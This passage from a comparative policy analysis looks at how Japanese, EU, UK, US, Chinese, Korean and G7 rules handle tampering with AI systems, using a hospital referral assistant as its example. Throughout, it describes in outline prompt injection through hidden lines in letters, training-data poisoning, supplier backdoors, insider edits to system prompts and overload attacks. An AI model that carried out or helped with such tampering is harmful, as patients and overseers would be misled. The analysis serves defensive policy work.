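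The two positions can be reconciled. A legal minimum could require a medical service to give a few specific guarantees, such as a way for staff to stop its AI, without requiring it to block every attack. MIC said only that it would consider the consumer group's comment in future policy, so for now the hospital has to get these protections through its contract.

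## The duty in other countries' rules and international standards

In the European Union, the hospital would eventually have a law to rely on as well as a contract. Most other governments, like Japan's, have published detailed advice on tampering that carries no penalty. Their wording differs in ways that can determine whether a stolen login or an overloaded model counts as a breach.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

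The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies its clearest duty against tampering only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their weaknesses to change how people use them, what they produce or how well they work.

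Under the same paragraph, technical measures should deal, where appropriate, with poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The measures have to cover preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling such attacks. Japan's business guidelines have no such list in their main text, but MIC's technical guidelines provide one.

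Under EU rules, a "provider" puts a system on the market under its own name and a "deployer" uses it at work. Here the provider is the company that built the assistant, and the deployer is the hospital. The duty of resilience falls on the provider. This duty is hard to meet for backdoors, because the provider has to guard against poisoning in the language model it bought, which counts as a pre-trained component, but only the model's developer knows what it was trained on.

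Article 25 of the Act partly solves this by requiring a company that supplies components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changes the rules so that breaching this obligation can now lead to a fine.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

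It's unclear which date would apply to the referral assistant. The list of uses includes emergency patient triage, but most referral letters don't concern emergencies. If the assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, the later date applies. The Commission could then relax Article 15 for it if medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify such cases.

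If a provider sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for older systems could discourage security improvements, because a provider might lose it by rebuilding its assistant to keep commands separate from data.

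### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

Article 15 doesn't set a required level of resilience. The EU leaves that to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

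For Article 15(5), that standard is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, went out for comment in May. Under the draft, the provider describes the system and its surroundings, finds vulnerabilities, identifies threats, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result, in that order. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's catalogue entry for the draft, gives 15 July as the end of the public enquiry. The standards bodies then have to work through the comments before the Commission can publish a reference to the standard.

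The draft covers attacks unevenly. Poisoned data, poisoned models, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws take up about eleven pages, with advice on each under the five verbs from Article 15. Threats to generative AI, including prompt injection, get about one page, although the hospital is far more likely to encounter a hidden instruction in a letter than a poisoned model.

CEN-CENELEC's definitions are more useful. It treats system prompts as part of a system's configuration, and its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a model retrieves while running. Editing the hospital's referral criteria would therefore be a poisoning attack, which is consistent with MIC's view of planted documents.

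Under the principles in CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, providers also don't have to guarantee resilience, since nobody can eliminate every risk. A provider that can't reasonably take a measure may replace it with another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Instead of requiring a particular result, "shall be resilient" would then mean something close to Japan's reasonable measures, except that the provider would have to write down its reasons and show them to an authority.

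### Developers of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act already applies to general-purpose models that could cause "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Recital 114, this duty applies whether the developer sells the model alone or inside a product, so it could cover the model inside the referral assistant.

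This duty barely covers tampering that alters a model. *Recital 115*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, unauthorised access, cyberattacks and ways around safety measures. Most of these involve a model leaving its developer's control. Someone who plants 250 documents on public websites to poison a model's training data hasn't gained access to anything, so the list would cover this only as a kind of cyberattack.

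The EU's Code of Practice for these developers has a similar emphasis. Commitment 6, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) compares with companies' actual practice, covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, and must take measures against insiders. The security requirement doesn't apply to models less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market, according to a summary by METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models.

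The exemption has the same weakness as RAND's levels, because attackers can still tamper with a model they have no need to steal. As open models improve, more of the models that businesses rely on will fall outside the commitment.

Developers had a year to comply before anyone could penalise them. During that year the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, received information and held technical talks with the companies. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrections. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over such models.

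### The United Kingdom

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, including Japan. The aim was for AI systems to work as intended, be available when needed and not reveal sensitive data to unauthorised people. The Japanese duty covers the first two in one sentence.

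In January 2025 the UK government followed with a code of practice. ISC2's *UK Software Security AI Codes of Practice* (2025) describes it as voluntary, with 13 principles for developers, system operators, data custodians and end users. Under the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, developers and operators "shall" give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risk of each. Developers also have to investigate outside suppliers before using them.

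The code also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts. PwC made a similar request to MIC, but MIC only restated the guidelines' purpose, so the British advice is better on this point.

The code's "shall" requirements bind only those who choose to follow it. In its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, presents the code as a starting point for a global standard. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. That standard is separate from the draft for Article 15, so following it doesn't create a presumption that a provider meets the AI Act. DSIT also repeated a promise to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, which wouldn't include a small firm selling a referral assistant.

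### The United States

The US Congress hasn't passed a general AI law, and the main federal texts are voluntary. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes a secure system as one that maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. It separately defines resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected events and, if necessary, fail safely and gradually. A hospital that falls back on reading letters by hand would meet that description.

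NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, sorts them by the attacker's goal. These goals include disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity, compromising privacy and, for generative AI, getting round restrictions on use. The taxonomy therefore treats stopping a system and altering it as equal categories of attack. However, it only defines terms and creates no duty to prevent these attacks.

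In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Together with the unfinished control overlays, the draft will probably give American organisations the most detailed advice available, but each organisation decides how much of it to adopt.

California has gone further for the largest developers. Its Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires them to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers only the weights, but it mentions both alteration and insiders, which the EU's wording for similar companies doesn't. Each violation of the law can cost up to $1 million.

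Many of the companies concerned had already made such promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that in every company policy it studied in 2024, the developer committed to securing its weights as its models became more dangerous.

### China

China's advice comes mainly from TC260, the committee that writes its national cybersecurity standards. The committee published an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025. The second version separates risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and the wider social effects of its use.

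In January 2026 the committee's secretariat circulated a draft practice guide that turns the framework into steps for organisations in every sector. A statistics centre under China's National Health Commission helped to write it, alongside banks and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. An organisation following the draft would:

1. Put its AI application in one of five risk levels, from low to especially serious.
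2. Rate the security ability of every party that builds or runs the application.
3. Improve or replace any party whose rating is below the application's risk level.
4. Plan in advance for a person to take over, for a return to an earlier version and for an emergency shutdown.
5. Check training data for poisoning, block prompt injection and look for backdoors that suppliers might have introduced.
6. Repeat the security tests every year, and start the design again if it no longer works after a major incident or change.

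Neither the Japanese nor the European text has anything like the third step. If the hospital put its assistant at the fourth level and the provider scored only two, the provider would have to improve or lose the contract. This addresses a weakness in Japan's approach, where "reasonable" measures depend partly on what a business can afford. The third step also relies heavily on the ratings, so a bad score could shut out a small company with one excellent product.

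The draft treats stopping a system mainly as a remedy. Operators of systems that share physical space with people should provide a shutdown that is easy to work by hand, and major incidents should trigger a shutdown or a switch to a backup. Even a planned retirement has to wait until customers have moved elsewhere, so that a sudden stop doesn't hurt anyone. The draft gives no specific advice on overload attacks, although its list of abbreviations includes DDoS, a flood of traffic from many computers at once.

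Another unusual provision encourages operators to set up funds in advance for victims of serious accidents and to pay them immediately, without waiting to establish fault. This could help a patient's family more than a stricter rule about prompt injection, because nobody might ever prove whether a hidden line, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake caused a wrong ranking.

The guide is a draft and carries no penalty of its own, but China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to protect them from interference, damage and unauthorised access.

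### South Korea, Singapore and the G7

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies with very large models to manage risks and respond to safety incidents. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes some medical uses, must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The Act has no sentence like Japan's about tampering, so a regulator would have to treat tampering as one of the risks that companies must manage.

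Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures, also voluntary. Both cover AI systems from planning to disposal. In 2025 the agency proposed an addition on AI agents, which MIC's guidance still doesn't cover.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which Japan recommends to developers of the most advanced systems, gives much the same advice as the EU's Recital 115 on securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Unlike the recital, it also covers insiders. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported publicly on how they follow the code, nine of them Japanese companies, according to MIC and METI.

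### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | Mentions alteration? | Mentions stopping by an attacker? | Main measures | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: business guidelines | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Reasonable measures by the standard of the time | No penalty, but a court may consider it |
| EU: Article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No | Measures against five kinds of attack or weakness | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
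| EU: Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general models | No | No | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | The same maximum fines, since August 2026 |
| UK: 2023 guidelines and 2025 code | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Minimal permissions, supplier checks, logs of prompt changes | Nothing |
| US: NIST framework and taxonomy | Nobody | Yes | Yes | Chosen by each organisation | Nothing |
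| California: Senate Bill 53 | The largest developers | Yes, of unreleased weights | No | A published security framework that the company follows | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China: draft practice guide | Nobody | Yes, of outputs | No | Poisoning checks, injection filters, access control, emergency shutdown | Nothing under the guide |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Companies with very large models, operators of high-impact AI | No | No | Risk management, human oversight, records | Orders to correct, then fines up to 30 million won |
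| G7: code of conduct | Nobody | No | No | Physical, cyber and insider safeguards | Nothing |

The maximum fine listed for breaching Article 15 is taken from *Article 15*, a compliance guide by Fraunhofer FOKUS. "Nothing" in the last column applies only to the rule itself. A patient could still sue in any of these countries, and someone who breaks into a system usually commits a crime.

### Outsiders, insiders and suppliers

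The Japanese duty covers unauthorised manipulation by anyone, while Article 15(5) specifies that the manipulation is by an unauthorised third party. The clinic that hides a line in its letter is clearly an unauthorised third party. An engineer at the provider who secretly adds a line favouring a friend's clinic is harder to classify, because an employee isn't obviously a third party to the employer's own system.

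The AI Act doesn't define "third party". EU data protection law does, and its definition excludes staff who process data under their organisation's authority. But the regulators who interpret that law treat an employee as a third party if the employee looks up data without permission for their own purposes. If a court read the AI Act the same way, the engineer would become a third party as soon as they exceeded their permission. That reading would also fit the word "unauthorised", which would add little if every third party were an outsider.

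CEN-CENELEC's draft standard makes this more doubtful. Its introduction repeats "unauthorized third parties", but its definition of cybersecurity, taken from the Act's preamble, refers to "malicious third parties". An engineer who corrects a spelling mistake without going through the review is unauthorised but not malicious. The draft's definition of an attack, taken from an international security standard, does not limit who carries it out.

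An honest mistake, such as the technician loading last year's criteria, probably falls under the EU's robustness requirement rather than its security requirement. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, particularly those that arise when people use them.

The largest gap is tampering by suppliers. A provider that hides a function in its own update isn't a third party on any natural reading, so the hospital would have to rely on other parts of the law. American procurement law has the opposite problem. The appeal judges in Anthropic's case counted even openly disclosed training restrictions as manipulation, so the law's broad wording can catch an honest supplier whose terms the customer dislikes. The Japanese wording avoids both problems if "unauthorised" means outside the agreed procedure.

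Overloading the assistant until it stops also alters its performance, even though this doesn't change any answer and Article 15(5) doesn't mention stopping. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and an assistant that produces no ranks by 8 a.m. has lost that ability. A letter that makes the model do excessive processing would probably count as altering performance too, since the ranks may arrive after the clinicians need them.

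That argument is good enough for a court, but a provider following the draft standard might never think of it. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines attacks to include disabling something, and it lists availability among the properties that incidents can harm. But its chapters on measures and testing have no heading for availability, and it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A flood of traffic is a conventional attack, so it falls under those standards. A logic puzzle hidden in a letter exploits the way the model works, and each group of standards could leave it to the other.

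Another EU law, on the cybersecurity of products with digital parts, does require protection against denial of service. The European Commission's *Recital 77* links the two laws by stating that risk assessments under the product law should cover AI-specific attacks. But the product law excludes medical devices, and the referral assistant may be one.

A hospital can avoid most of these doubts by writing its own clause. It could require the provider to protect the assistant from being changed or stopped outside the agreed procedure, "including by the provider's own staff and software agents".

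### Binding rules and guidance

The case for guidance has become stronger since 2024. MIC and METI have revised their guidelines every spring, while the EU adopted a binding rule and then postponed it by 16 months for the listed uses because the standards were not finished. In December 2026, Article 15 gives an EU hospital no more help with tampering than the *AI Guidelines for Business* give a Japanese hospital. The EU hospital also has less practical advice, because MIC's worked examples are free, while DIN charges at least €149.80 for the English draft of the European standard.

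Binding rules can also leave technical questions open. Article 15 repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", much as the Japanese duty relies on "reasonable", so whoever writes the standard decides what the rule requires in practice. *The risk of unreliable standards*, published in Internet Policy Review, criticises the EU for this. The European Parliament had proposed a larger role for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but this wasn't adopted, and it isn't clear how far outsiders can take part in the standards work.

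A fine that a large company could absorb might ruin a small one. The AI Act reduces this risk by limiting small firms' fines to the lower of the two maximum amounts, and the Omnibus extends that treatment to somewhat larger firms. A small provider with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000 for breaching Article 15, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million. The cost of documenting every threat and test doesn't fall as closely in line with company size, and it would be a noticeable burden for the provider of a modest referral assistant.

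On the other side, the people whom tampering harms usually have no say in the security. A hospital can bargain with its provider, but a patient whose letter drops down the queue can't. Banerjee and Aarne's point about incentives applies here too. Companies have their own reasons to protect weights from theft, because the weights are very valuable to them, but weaker reasons to look for a backdoor that would harm only somebody else's patients. So the voluntary promises that METR found, which mostly concern securing weights, are weak evidence of how well companies would prevent alteration without a law.

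*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the EU Code's measures with what companies were already doing voluntarily. Overlap between the two suggests that the requirements are reasonable, but also that some companies would have taken the measures anyway. The rules then matter most for companies that wouldn't have, and for holding the others to their promises when competition makes those promises harder to keep.

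Companies may be more likely to take up a code when it helps them meet a legal duty. Twenty-five organisations have reported under the G7 code, which has no legal force. More than 180 have signed an EU code that helps companies meet a binding duty to label AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The comparison is rough, because far more businesses generate content than develop advanced models, and writing a detailed public report takes more work than signing a code.

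A binding rule helps most with obtaining evidence. xAI alone decided what the public learned about the change to Grok's prompt, and Japanese guidance gives no official a right to the logs. In the EU, the AI Office will have much stronger powers over high-risk systems built on the provider's own model. Under the Omnibus, AI Office staff can enter the provider's premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms during an inspection. National authorities generally supervise medical devices and systems built on another company's model. They could ask for the approval record for a suspicious change, which a hospital might never obtain by itself.

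Inspections create a security risk because each outsider with access to a model is another possible way in for attackers, according to the RUSI study of outside evaluators. Inspectors can read logs and approval records without write access, so this risk is a reason to limit their access rather than to abandon inspections.

It is too early to judge whether the threat of fines reduces tampering. The Commission has had its powers over general models for only four months, and the high-risk duty hasn't started. Governments don't need to wait for that evidence to legally require things an inspector can check quickly, such as a log of changes, a record of who approved each one and a way for staff to stop the system. Filters, detectors and tests change too quickly for a statute, so they are better covered by guidance that officials can update every year. Japan already has such guidance. It could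 add these legal requirements for medical and other high-stakes systems with a short law, without a European-style standard.
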